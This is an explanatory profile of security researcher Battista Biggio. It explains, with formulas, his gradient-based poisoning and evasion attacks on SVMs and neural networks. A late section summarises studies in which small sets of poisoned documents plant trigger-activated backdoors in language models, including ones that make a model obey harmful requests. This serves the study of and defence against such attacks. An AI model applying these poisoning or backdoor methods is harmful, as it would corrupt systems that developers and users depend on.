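# Battista Biggio: career and work in machine learning security

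## Career at Cagliari: doctorate, posts, company and honours

Battista Biggio is a professor of computer engineering at the University of Cagliari, in Sardinia. He studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail, and how to test whether defences against them work. He became known for two papers. The first, from 2012, showed how an attacker could corrupt a model by adding bad examples to its training data, and ten years later it won the Test of Time Award of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The second, from 2013, showed how to alter an input so that an already trained model gets it wrong.

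In his online CV, *Battista Biggio*, Biggio writes that his team was the first to formalise such attacks as optimisation problems and to demonstrate them by using gradients to compute which small change raises a model's error fastest. His research group's web page, sAIfer Lab's *Pattern Recognition and Applications Lab*, makes much the same claim, as does Elicsir's *Battista Biggio*, a biography from an Italian non-profit that lists him among its teachers. The wording is so similar that all three probably come from the group, so they count as one source.

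### Poisoning and evasion

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. Given thousands of emails marked as spam or legitimate, it learns which words go with which label and uses them to sort new mail. Classifiers are usually built on the assumption that new inputs will resemble the training examples and that nobody has tampered with either. This is reasonable for sorting photographs of leaves, but not for spam filters, intrusion detectors and fingerprint readers, where attackers have a reason to adapt. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010) criticised the theory of the time for ignoring this problem in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*.

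In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data so that the trained model is prone to errors. This is a realistic threat because, as Pintor, Orrú and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cybersecurity and AI*, operators often retrain a model while it is in use to keep up with changes in the data, and some of the new data may come from the attacker. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes the input. In their survey of the field, *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) give the example of a spammer who misspells words that a filter associates with spam and adds words that usually occur in legitimate mail.

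### Degrees and posts

Biggio took all his degrees at the University of Cagliari: a bachelor's in electronic engineering in 2004, a master's in 2006 (both with honours) and a doctorate in electronic engineering and computer science in 2010. He has worked in the university's Department of Electrical and Electronic Engineering since 2007. He was a postdoctoral fellow there from 2010 to 2016, funded partly by a grant from the Sardinian regional government. The only post outside Cagliari on his CV is a 2011 visit to the University of Tübingen in Germany, where he worked on poisoned training data.

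Biggio became a tenure-track assistant professor in 2017, an associate professor in 2022 and a full professor in 2024. Italian universities normally appoint associate and full professors from people who hold a national scientific qualification for that grade. He obtained the qualification for associate professor in 2017 and for full professor in 2020–2021.

Biggio was still at Cagliari in 2026. That spring the University of Cagliari (2026) named him as research supervisor in an advertisement for a one-year postdoctoral job on CoEvolution, a project on trustworthy machine learning that runs until the end of September 2027. Elicsir's biography, online in July 2026, lists him in the same chair, and there is no sign that he has moved since.

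### PRALab and its problems

Biggio joined the Pattern Recognition and Applications Laboratory (PRALab). Fabio Roli, an engineer with a doctorate from Genoa, came to Cagliari in 1995 and founded the lab the next year, "from scratch", as Roli (2025) writes in his *Curriculum Vitae*. The lab first specialised in multiple classifier systems, which combine the decisions of several classifiers, and in 2000 it hosted the first international workshop on the subject.

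Many of its early contracts were unrelated to security. Roli lists fault diagnosis in circuits for a railway signalling company and the analysis of food products. Security work began gradually, with a project on computer networks in 2001. From 2005, the Internet provider Tiscali funded work on Internet security with 300,000 euros.

Biggio and Roli recount that spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with software that extracts text from images. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots, and researchers turned to classifiers that used visual features. Image spam peaked in 2006 and 2007, just as Biggio was starting out at the department.

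The lab also studied this kind of attacker in biometrics, where an impostor may present an artificial fingerprint to the sensor. Since 2009 its members have organised LivDet, a competition held every two years to compare systems that detect such fakes. Biggio and his co-authors won a best-paper award from the journal *IET Biometrics* in 2014 for a 2012 paper on how well biometric systems withstand real spoofing attacks.

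His 2010 paper with Giorgio Fumera and Roli brought the lab's old speciality to the new problem. It concerns linear classifiers, which give each feature of an input a weight and add up the results:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

For a spam filter, $x_i$ might be 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and a positive total means spam. Pintor and colleagues, discussing the lab's later work on malware, explain that training tends to put most of the weight on a few features, so an attacker has to change only those. If a message scores 4 because $b$ is −1 and a single word contributes 5, deleting that word lowers the score to −1 and the message gets through. If five words contribute 1 each instead, the spammer has to delete all five to reach the same score, which may remove most of the advertisement.

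Biggio and colleagues asked whether two standard ways of building an ensemble, bagging and the random subspace method, could implement a strategy that other researchers had recently proposed for making linear classifiers more robust. Bagging trains each member of the ensemble on a random resample of the training examples, while the random subspace method trains each member on a random subset of the features. This could help because the average of several linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier with averaged weights, so a word that dominates one member loses influence if other members were trained without it.

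The experiments gave only "some hints on the potential usefulness" of ensembles against an adversary, but even a hint was new, because people had mostly recommended ensembles for other reasons. The 2010 experiments could not include Biggio's optimised attacks, which came two and three years later, so the paper leaves open how well the ensembles would have stood up to an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

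Biggio, Fumera and Roli wrote *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* while Biggio was still a postdoc, and posted it in 2017. They wanted designers to simulate attacks before choosing a model, and one of their test cases was network intrusion. Some intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. The operators collect the training traffic from the live network and assume that it is clean, so an attacker can send packets during the collection to shift what the detector learns as normal.

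The three built such a detector from a one-class support vector machine (SVM). An ordinary SVM separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin, while the one-class version they used learns from normal traffic alone. Their detector represented each packet only by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurred in it. An attacker can easily exploit this by shuffling the bytes of a malicious packet. The shuffled packet is harmless, so a filter has little reason to discard it, but it has exactly the same byte counts as the intrusion he means to send later.

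For training they used 20,000 legitimate packets from one day of a web server's traffic, and for testing 20,000 from the next day plus 205 malicious samples. They then added attack packets to the training set until these made up half of it. The design choice under study was γ, a setting in the function by which this SVM measures how alike two packets are:

$$k(x, x') = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$$

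With a large γ, only near-identical packets count as alike. On clean data, γ = 0.5 did slightly better than γ = 0.01, so someone choosing γ by an ordinary evaluation would have picked 0.5. But once attack packets made up about 1% of the training set, the detector with γ = 0.5 was already doing worse than the one with γ = 0.01, which hardly changed until attack packets passed 30%. A large γ makes the model form a narrow peak around every training packet, including the attacker's, and the real intrusions later fall on the peaks around the attacker's packets.

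This setup rather favours the attacker. The researchers copied the byte counts of the test intrusions into the training set without building working packets, and they reported results for only two values of γ. I would not rely much on the exact percentages for other networks, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli themselves warn that such results depend on the data.

More generally, the model that performs best on clean data can perform much worse than others under attack, and a designer who measures only ordinary accuracy cannot detect this.

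### Pluribus One

In 2015 Biggio, Roli and other researchers from the university founded the security company Pluribus One as a spin-off. Another founder, Davide Ariu, has led it. In *Eng. Davide Ariu (Pluribus One)*, an interview with Rugolo about the firm's plans for 2024, Ariu said that all the founders came from the University of Cagliari and that he had 15 years of research experience.

The company's main product, Seer Box, is software that customers install on their own systems to find weaknesses in their web applications and block attacks on them. Pluribus One markets its technology as the first "Application Detection and Response" product made entirely in Europe. This work differs somewhat from Biggio's papers, which are about attacks on learning algorithms themselves, although Ariu told Rugolo that the firm needs machine learning skills to detect attacks. The company also has close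 ties to the university. The two exchange staff, and in 2023 the company committed to paying for a three-year doctoral scholarship at Cagliari.

Biggio's CV, from about 2025, lists him as co-founder and R&D manager of Pluribus One, "2015-present". Pluribus One says it joined Alfa Group, an Italian cybersecurity and anti-fraud business, in March 2026. Andersen (2026), the firm that advised the buyer, announced in May that Alfa had acquired a majority stake.

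Biggio was R&D manager until at least 2025, but it is unclear whether he still is. Elicsir's 2026 biography doesn't mention the company, though the biography is short, so the omission is weak evidence that he left. The University of Cagliari biography that does mention it dates from April 2024 and describes him only as a co-founder, which he will remain whoever owns the firm. Roli, who had the same title, gives 2024 as the end of his own time there.

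### Roli's move and sAIfer Lab

Roli returned to Genoa in November 2021 as a professor at the university where he had studied. By his own account, he has remained director of PRALab throughout, and since November 2023 he has been affiliated with both Genoa and Cagliari. The University of Genoa's *Fabio Roli* page shows him teaching there in 2025–2026, including a course on trustworthy artificial intelligence.

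In 2024 PRALab and Genoa's SmartLab formed sAIfer Lab, with Roli as director. In April 2025 Roli said it had 70 staff. Biggio is its research co-director for AI security. PRALab still exists, and Biggio is one of its five research directors, alongside Fumera, Giorgio Giacinto, Davide Maiorca and Gian Luca Marcialis.

The Cagliari side has also grown. In 2023 Pintor and colleagues counted ten professors of all ranks under Roli; sAIfer Lab later counted fourteen, plus more than 25 postdocs, doctoral students and research associates. The group also produces software such as SecML, a Python library that developers can use to try poisoning and evasion attacks on their own models. It takes part in ELSA, an EU-funded European network on secure and safe AI.

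### Offices and honours

Biggio became an associate editor of *Pattern Recognition*, an Elsevier journal, in 2017 and has been its Associate Editor-in-Chief since 2023. He was also an associate editor of the *International Journal of Machine Learning and Cybernetics* (2017–2018), *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* (2017–2019) and *IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine* (2019–2020).

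He has also been an area chair at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 2023 to 2025, and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, in 2025. Area chairs have a senior role in deciding which submissions a conference accepts, and researchers do not often serve at that level at both conferences.

Biggio's biographies give different dates for his term as chair of TC1, the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) committee on statistical pattern recognition. His CV gives 2018–2021, while the University of Cagliari and Elicsir give 2016–2020. The end dates may be closer than they look, since the IAPR held its 2020 workshops on the subject in January 2021. The two-year difference in start dates is harder to explain. Roli chaired the same committee for four years, from 2004 to 2008, which makes 2016–2020 slightly more plausible,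 but this is a guess from one precedent and doesn't settle which dates are correct.

The IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, made him a Fellow from 1 January 2025 "for contributions to the security of machine learning". According to the IEEE Computer Society (2024), the board elevated 338 people that year from 1,058 nominations, or about one in three. Sardegna Ieri Oggi Domani, a Sardinian news site, reports that only 0.1% of members receive the grade in any year. The two figures are compatible because very few members are ever nominated.

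Google gave Biggio a Security and Privacy Research Award in 2022 for his work on attacks against machine learning, and *Wild Patterns* won a medal from *Pattern Recognition*. According to Elicsir, he is also a Fellow of the IAPR, which he joined in 2008. The date of the fellowship is uncertain, but it is probably recent, because his CV from about 2025 still lists him as an ordinary member.

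## The Tübingen visit and the 2012 paper on poisoned training data

Biggio was at the University of Tübingen, in southern Germany, from 12 May to 12 November 2011. According to his author note in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, he worked there on how learning algorithms cope with contaminated training data. He collaborated with Pavel Laskov and Blaine Nelson, who had both published on attacks against learning systems before he arrived.

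### Laskov and Nelson

Laskov studied in Moscow and earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of Delaware in 2001, according to his University of Liechtenstein staff profile, *Prof. Dr. Pavel Laskov*. He then worked at a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, where he led a government-funded project on machine learning for intrusion detection. He came to Tübingen in 2009 on a Heisenberg fellowship from the German Research Foundation, according to *Pavel Laskov, Ph.D*, a profile from the Berlin science park Adlershof.

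Laskov had two kinds of relevant experience. In 2010 he and Marius Kloft had published a study of attacks on anomaly detectors that keep learning while in use. Earlier, in *Incremental Support Vector Learning* (2006), Laskov, Gehl and colleagues had looked for a fast and numerically stable way to update an SVM when its training data change, without retraining it from scratch. The 2012 attack depends on this kind of technique because it changes one training point repeatedly and needs a new SVM each time.

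Nelson finished his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010. While there, he was the first author of a 2008 paper on corrupting a spam filter through its training data, and he co-wrote several more on poisoning anomaly detectors. The University of Tübingen's *Dr. Blaine Nelson* lists him as a postdoc there from March 2011. A Humboldt Foundation record shows that Laskov hosted an unnamed postdoc from Berkeley starting on 1 March 2011. This was almost certainly Nelson, since the dates match and the 2012 paper thanks the foundation.

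Biggio brought experience with spam filters, biometrics and ensembles. He had also done some work on poisoning. In 2011, he and four Cagliari colleagues published a paper on bagging as a defence against it.

The three wrote two papers together in 2011. *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments* (Nelson, Biggio and Laskov, 2011) was for a workshop on AI and security. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), they assumed an attacker who controls some of the training data and showed that he could subvert an SVM. They also proposed a simple defence, which was to correct the table of similarities between training points that the SVM learns from. They called this work a preliminary investigation, and the ICML paper followed the next year. Laskov and Nelson were also among Biggio's co-authors on the 2013 evasion paper,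 and Nelson later took a postdoc at Cagliari.

### Poisoning before 2012

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) stated that researchers had previously studied poisoning "only for simple anomaly detection methods". Such a detector might learn only the centre of normal traffic. An attacker can add points near the edge to shift that centre towards the traffic he wants to hide.

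The practical attacks had mostly hit simple models, though "only" is a little too strong. Nelson's 2008 target was a spam filter, and the three had already attacked SVMs in 2011. Theorists had also studied malicious errors in training data since at least 1993. According to the University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov now works, the three wondered in 2011 whether such attacks would also work against the much more complex algorithms in mainstream use. They chose SVMs because these were popular and had a well-developed theory, Biggio explained in a 2022 talk summarised in AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022).

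### How the attack works

An SVM gives each input a score and decides the class by its sign:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i k(x_i, x) + b$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training point $x_i$, either +1 or −1, and the kernel $k$ measures how similar two points are. Training sets $b$ and a weight $\alpha_i$ for each point, between 0 and a fixed limit $C$. Only the points with nonzero weights, called support vectors, affect the score and determine the boundary.

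The attacker may add one training point, $x_c$, with a label of his choice. He first collects a validation set: $m$ correctly labelled examples that the SVM does not train on. He then looks for the point that makes the retrained SVM do worst on them, as measured by the hinge loss:

$$\ell(x, y) = \max(0,\ 1 - y f(x))$$

If an example has label +1 and scores 2, its loss is 0. If it scores 0.3, it is still on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and the loss is 0.7. If it scores −1, the SVM gets it wrong and the loss is 2. The attacker uses this rather than the number of errors because the number of errors changes in jumps, so it usually gives no hint of which way to move the point. His objective is

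$$\max_{x_c} L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

where $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained on the original data plus $x_c$.

Training an SVM is a convex problem, which means that any solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall. The attacker's problem is non-convex. Moving $x_c$ changes both its similarity to other points and the weights that the SVM assigns, and the score multiplies the two. The loss as a function of $x_c$ can therefore have several peaks, and an attacker who always moves uphill may reach one that isn't the highest.

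To move uphill he needs the gradient. He could estimate it by shifting the point a little in each direction and retraining, but for an image of 784 pixels this would take 784 retrainings per step. Biggio and his co-authors instead used the conditions that every optimally trained SVM satisfies:

- If $\alpha_i = 0$, the point lies safely beyond the margin, with $y_i f(x_i) > 1$.
- If $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and $C$, the point lies exactly on the margin, with $y_i f(x_i) = 1$.
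- If $\alpha_i = C$, the point lies inside the margin or on the wrong side, with $y_i f(x_i) < 1$.

The sum of all $\alpha_i y_i$ must also be zero. Now suppose the attack point moves by a tiny amount. The points on the margin have to stay on it, so their weights and $b$ must shift by exactly enough to compensate. This gives a set of linear equations:

$$Q_{ss}\, d\alpha_s + y_s\, db = -\alpha_c\, dQ_{sc}, \qquad y_s^\top d\alpha_s = 0$$

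The subscript $s$ stands for the points on the margin, and $Q_{ij}$ is $y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j)$. The only unknowns are $d\alpha_s$ and $db$, the changes in the weights and in $b$. The attacker knows or can calculate everything else from the current SVM and the direction of the move, so he can solve the equations and predict how the SVM will respond before retraining it. He then puts the predicted changes into the hinge loss to get the gradient.

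The change is proportional to $\alpha_c$, the weight of the attack point. If that weight falls to zero, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls, so the attacker starts with a point deep in the wrong class. To attack a classifier of 7s and 1s, for example, he copies a 7 and labels it 1. He then computes the gradient, moves the point a short distance, updates the SVM and repeats, until the loss stops growing noticeably. The steps must be short because the prediction holds only while every training point stays in the same one of the three groups. With a linear kernel, he must also limit how far the point can go, since the loss can grow without bound as the point moves away from the other data.

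The same method works for non-linear kernels because the data appear in the equations only through kernel values. The attacker needs only the gradient of $k(x_i, x_c)$ with respect to $x_c$. This gradient is $x_i$ for a linear kernel and $\gamma\, k(x_i, x_c)(x_i - x_c)$ for a kernel such as $e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_c \rVert^2 / 2}$.

The 2012 method was an advance for the attacker because it changes the actual input. A non-linear kernel implicitly maps inputs into another space, often a very large one, and separates them there. Earlier methods for non-linear models designed the attack point in that space, and the attacker had no practical way to convert it back into an image or a message.

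### The handwritten digits

The three first tried the attack on artificial data with two coordinates and 25 training points per class. With only two dimensions, they could check the results by placing the attack point at each position in a square, retraining, and mapping the error. With a non-linear kernel, the attack reached the highest classification error in the square, and with a linear kernel it ended at a corner of the permitted area. The method therefore found good positions for the attack point here, but mapping the error this way is impossible for images with hundreds of pixels.

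The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The SVM had to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. It had a linear kernel and 100 training samples, and the attacker had 500 validation samples.

In the runs that the paper shows, adding a single attack point to 100 training points raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, which is at least ten extra mistakes per hundred digits. The attack point made up just under 1% of the training set.

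Flipping a random label did much less damage. The attack starts from a copied digit with the wrong label, so the starting error of 2–5% already includes the effect of one flip. The rest of the increase comes from changing the image. The attack straightened the lower stroke of the 7 until it looked more like a 1, rounded the bottom of the 9 like that of an 8, and added a ring of noise resembling a 0 to the 4.

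Biggio and colleagues also added several attack points one after another and averaged the results over many random training sets. The error rose steadily with the share of attack points. These averages are better evidence than the individual runs, which they present as examples, but the results varied a lot from one training set to another, which they attribute to the small samples.

A later study, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022, written around 2014), compared targeted and random label flips on five datasets with 500 training samples each. The attacker could change labels but not the examples themselves. When the attacker flipped 20% of the labels, the optimised attacks raised the error to almost 50% on most datasets, which is no better than guessing between two equally common classes. Random flips barely raised it to 30%.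 Choosing which labels to flip therefore helped the attacker on datasets other than MNIST too, although the attacker needed to change far more than 1% of the data.

### What the experiment leaves open

The attacker in the 2012 paper knows the learning algorithm and every training example. Biggio and his co-authors call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic but defend the assumption as a worst case. They suggest that a real attacker could collect a surrogate training set from the same source, but they do not test how much damage the attack would do with one.

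The method also requires the attacker to choose the label of his point, which is often impossible with spam because users decide which messages are junk. For many kinds of data, he would also have to build a real object with the features the method specifies. This is easy for an image, because the features are the pixels, but there may be no sensible email with the word counts he wants. The paper leaves both problems to future work.

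Biggio and his co-authors presented the use of non-linear kernels as a main advantage of their method, but tested them only on the two-dimensional data. The training set of 100 points was also tiny, and one point would probably matter much less among 100,000. The results show that an SVM can be very fragile, but give little indication of how much poisoned data an attacker would need against a large system.

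### The Test of Time Award

In July 2022 ICML gave its Test of Time Award to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, choosing their paper from the 244 at the 2012 conference. ICML's *Test of Time Award* (2022) lists two honourable mentions, including a paper on large-scale unsupervised learning by Quoc Le, Jeff Dean, Andrew Ng and others.

According to AIhub, the committee called the paper one of the earliest and most impactful on poisoning, and credited it with initiating thorough investigation of the problem and inspiring significant later work. In *Talks*, Biggio repeats his group's claim to have been first with gradient-based attacks. He may well be right, but the committee's "one of the earliest" is more cautious, and the paper claimed novelty only for attacks on kernel-based learning.

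### Later research on poisoning

As the committee said, much work followed. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey Biggio co-wrote that was published in a journal in 2023, reviews more than 100 papers. It counts about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences in computer vision alone. It describes poisoning attacks in general as bilevel optimisation, in which the attacker's search contains the model's training as an inner problem. The 2012 objective already had this form.

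Most of the field has since moved to other goals, however. Cinà and colleagues call attacks like the 2012 one indiscriminate because they are meant to raise the error on all inputs. A targeted attack makes the model fail on particular inputs. A backdoor attack makes it misbehave only when the input contains a certain trigger, so the damage is harder to notice in ordinary tests.

The survey cites evidence that companies worry more about poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning. But the real attacks it describes were crude and required no gradient calculations. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive statements by talking to it, and extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search.

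Biggio and his colleagues have themselves questioned the need for heavy optimisation. In 2021 they asked in the subtitle of *The Hammer and the Nut* whether bilevel optimisation is really necessary to poison linear classifiers. In 2024, twelve years after the SVM paper, he and five co-authors published an article in the magazine *Computer* on whether security against data poisoning is "there yet".

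Large language models have made data poisoning a more urgent problem because developers train them on enormous amounts of text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

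For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, about one six-thousandth of the single point's share in the digit experiment. The two results are not directly comparable, since making a model fail after a rare phrase is a different task from making it worse at everything. The researchers also assembled the documents from ordinary text, the trigger and random words, without computing any gradients. The 2012 paper and this one used different methods, but both found that a very small part of the training data can be enough to change how a model behaves.

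When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. In another experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

It is less clear how far these results extend. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250 documents only made models much smaller than the leading ones produce gibberish, which does not prove that so few could teach a model to leak data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured general damage on clean text, which is closer to the goal of the 2012 attack, and found that a model's sensitivity depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

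Larger model size can even help the defender. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted opinions in public discussions to make models prefer one of two entities. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a model trained on clean text. After instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, about 40% of this shift remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

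Later training doesn't always weaken an attack, though. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a test on a 4-billion-parameter model, also with 0.1% poison, that counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 tries. The success rate rose from 0.2% straight after pretraining to 20–24% after the later stages. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a single training run, but a developer who tested this model only after pretraining would have found almost nothing wrong.

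## The 2013 evasion paper and the question of who came first

Biggio's 2013 paper is about evasion attacks rather than poisoning. He illustrated evasion with a toy spam filter in his slides for an October 2025 conference talk. The linear filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and labels the message spam if the total is above zero.

| Word | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
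|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | present | misspelt |
| bang | +1 | present | misspelt |
| portfolio | +1 | present | present |
| winner | +1 | present | present |
| year | +1 | present | present |
| campus | −4 | absent | added |
| **Total** | | **+6 (spam)** | **−1 (legitimate)** |

A person can still read "st4rt" and "b4ng", but the filter no longer recognises them. The filter also gives "university" a weight of −3, so the spammer could reach the same total of −1 with only two changes, by adding that word and "campus" to the original advertisement. The best strategy against a linear filter is always to change the words with the largest weights first, whatever the rest of the message contains.

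A non-linear classifier has no such list of weights. The effect of changing one feature depends on all the others, and for a while this seemed to make non-linear classifiers safer.

### A detector that seemed hard to fool

Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, Biggio's host at Tübingen, built a detector that identified malicious PDF files by their structure alone. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013), they reported that a non-linear SVM caught 99.9% of malicious files and flagged about one benign file in 9,000, and they then tried to evade it.

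Šrndić and Laskov's method for linear SVMs, adding the feature with the most negative weight, did not work on the non-linear one. They therefore tried mimicry, copying all the features of the benign file that the SVM classified most confidently into the feature lists of 5,000 malicious test files. The SVM then missed 30 malicious files, up from 28. They gave the success rate as 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%. They put the same attack's success rate against a linear SVM at 50%.

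They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation. They guessed that the SVM's non-linear transformation hid the features that mattered, and that an attacker would find the transformation hard to invert. They recognised that evading such an SVM was a non-convex optimisation problem but did not try to solve it.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli recall that this result led them to ask what would happen if someone designed the attack specifically for non-linear classifiers. Copying features from one benign file is a crude attack, so a better one might still succeed where it failed.

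### Following the gradient

Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* at a machine learning conference in Prague in September 2013. The paper refuted Šrndić and Laskov's conjecture within the year, and both were among its eight authors.

The classifier gives each input $x$ a score $g(x)$ and calls it malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious input $x^0$ and looks for the altered version with the lowest score:

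$$x^* = \arg\min_x\ g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $d$ measures how much the attacker has changed the input, and $d_{\max}$ is the limit on that change. For spam, $d_{\max}$ might be the number of words he can alter before the advertisement stops making sense.

The attacker computes the gradient of $g$, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and repeats. If a step exceeds the budget, he moves back to the nearest permitted point. For a linear classifier the gradient is just the list of weights, and it is the same everywhere. For an SVM with the kernel $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$ it is

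$$\nabla g(x) = -2\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} (x - x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for malicious training points and −1 for legitimate ones. Going downhill therefore moves the input away from malicious support vectors and towards legitimate ones, and the nearest ones usually count most. This answers Šrndić and Laskov's point about the hidden transformation. The attacker doesn't need to invert it, because he only needs to know which way the score falls from where he is. The 2012 poisoning attack also followed a gradient, but here the model stays fixed, so he never has to work out how it would change after retraining.

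The method can get stuck, however. Biggio and colleagues also attacked small neural networks with a single hidden layer, whose gradient contains the factor $g(x)(1 - g(x))$, with $g$ now between 0 and 1. If the network is 99.9% sure that a file is malicious, this factor is about 0.001, and the gradient gives the attacker little indication of how to change the file. The attack may also end up far from any training data, where a surrogate's score is a poor guide to the real classifier's.

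Biggio and colleagues dealt with both problems by adding a second term:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{legitimate}} k\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum is large when $x$ is close to many of the attacker's $n$ legitimate samples, and $h$ sets what counts as close. With $\lambda = 0$, the attacker only lowers the score. With a larger $\lambda$, he also imitates legitimate inputs, which usually takes more changes but gives him a direction to follow where the score is flat.

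### The digits and the PDF files

The first experiment altered an image of a handwritten 3 so that an SVM classified it as a 7. The SVM was trained on 100 MNIST images, and the attacker knew everything about it. The attacker could change the pixels' brightness by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, equivalent to switching about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white.

Without imitation, the SVM soon classified the image as a 7, although it hardly looked like one. Imitation made the score fall more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. Biggio and colleagues called this a toy example, and it shows an attack on only one image, so it doesn't give a success rate.

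For the main experiment, Biggio and his co-authors collected 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, split them at random into training and test sets five times, and averaged the results. The features were counts of about 100 structural keywords. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, since removing parts of a PDF tends to break it.

In one version of the attack, the attacker knew the classifier completely. In the other, he knew only its features and type, so he trained a surrogate on 100 files that the real classifier had labelled and attacked the surrogate.

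- **Linear SVM:** almost every malicious file got through after 5 to 10 additions.
- **Non-linear SVM:** it held out somewhat longer, but the attack still worked. For one kernel setting, imitation raised the success rate considerably.
- **Neural network:** it seemed much more robust until the attacker used imitation. Before that, he could not even get started on many files because the score was flat.

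Without imitation, attacks through the surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge. This is probably the most important result for practice, because it means keeping the model secret gives little protection if an attacker can collect similar data.

The experiment was small. The researchers set each classifier to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files, but each test set had only about 250 benign files, so the setting depended on roughly one file. They also used different features from those in Šrndić and Laskov's detector, so they had not broken that detector. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov later studied attackers who lack full knowledge of a deployed system. According to Biggio and Roli, that study used the 2013 gradient attack and found that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

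### Barely visible changes to deep networks

In December 2013, three months after the Prague conference, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described something similar in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They worked mostly at Google and New York University, and wanted to understand what deep networks learn. These networks, which pass their input through many layers, had just become the best way to recognise objects in photographs.

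Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They also used gradients, through a standard optimisation method called L-BFGS. They succeeded with every image they tried, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". AlexNet, which had won the main image recognition contest in 2012, labelled one set of altered photographs "ostrich", though the changes were almost invisible. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

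Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a classifier was still right about half the time when the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of the network they were made for to zero.

The third finding was that the examples transferred. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for one network fooled a differently built network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time. They fooled a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The 5.9% rate is low, but it suggests that the weakness did not come entirely from one network or one training set.

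### Who was first?

In his 2025 slides, Biggio says that Szegedy, Goodfellow and colleagues "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples in 2014. He uses the year of their conference paper, which makes the gap between his 2013 paper and their work look longer than it was.

The independence of the two results is well supported. Szegedy and colleagues cite no earlier research on attacks against classifiers, and they started from a different question. Biggio and Roli say that Ian Goodfellow, one of Szegedy's co-authors, has explained the different starting points in a talk. In *Wild Patterns* they call the two results a "parallel discovery", a better description than "re-discovered" for results three months apart.

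Biggio's group has a good claim to the first gradient-based evasion of non-linear classifiers. Their 2013 paper says that earlier work on evasion had covered only linear and "convex-inducing" classifiers, which divide the inputs into two regions, at least one of them convex. They credit a 2002 technique by Polina Golland as a source for their method. Given an input to a kernel classifier, the technique finds the direction that moves the input towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, also calls the 2013 results the first to show that non-linear malware detectors can be vulnerable, but Biggio co-wrote the survey, so it isn't independent support.

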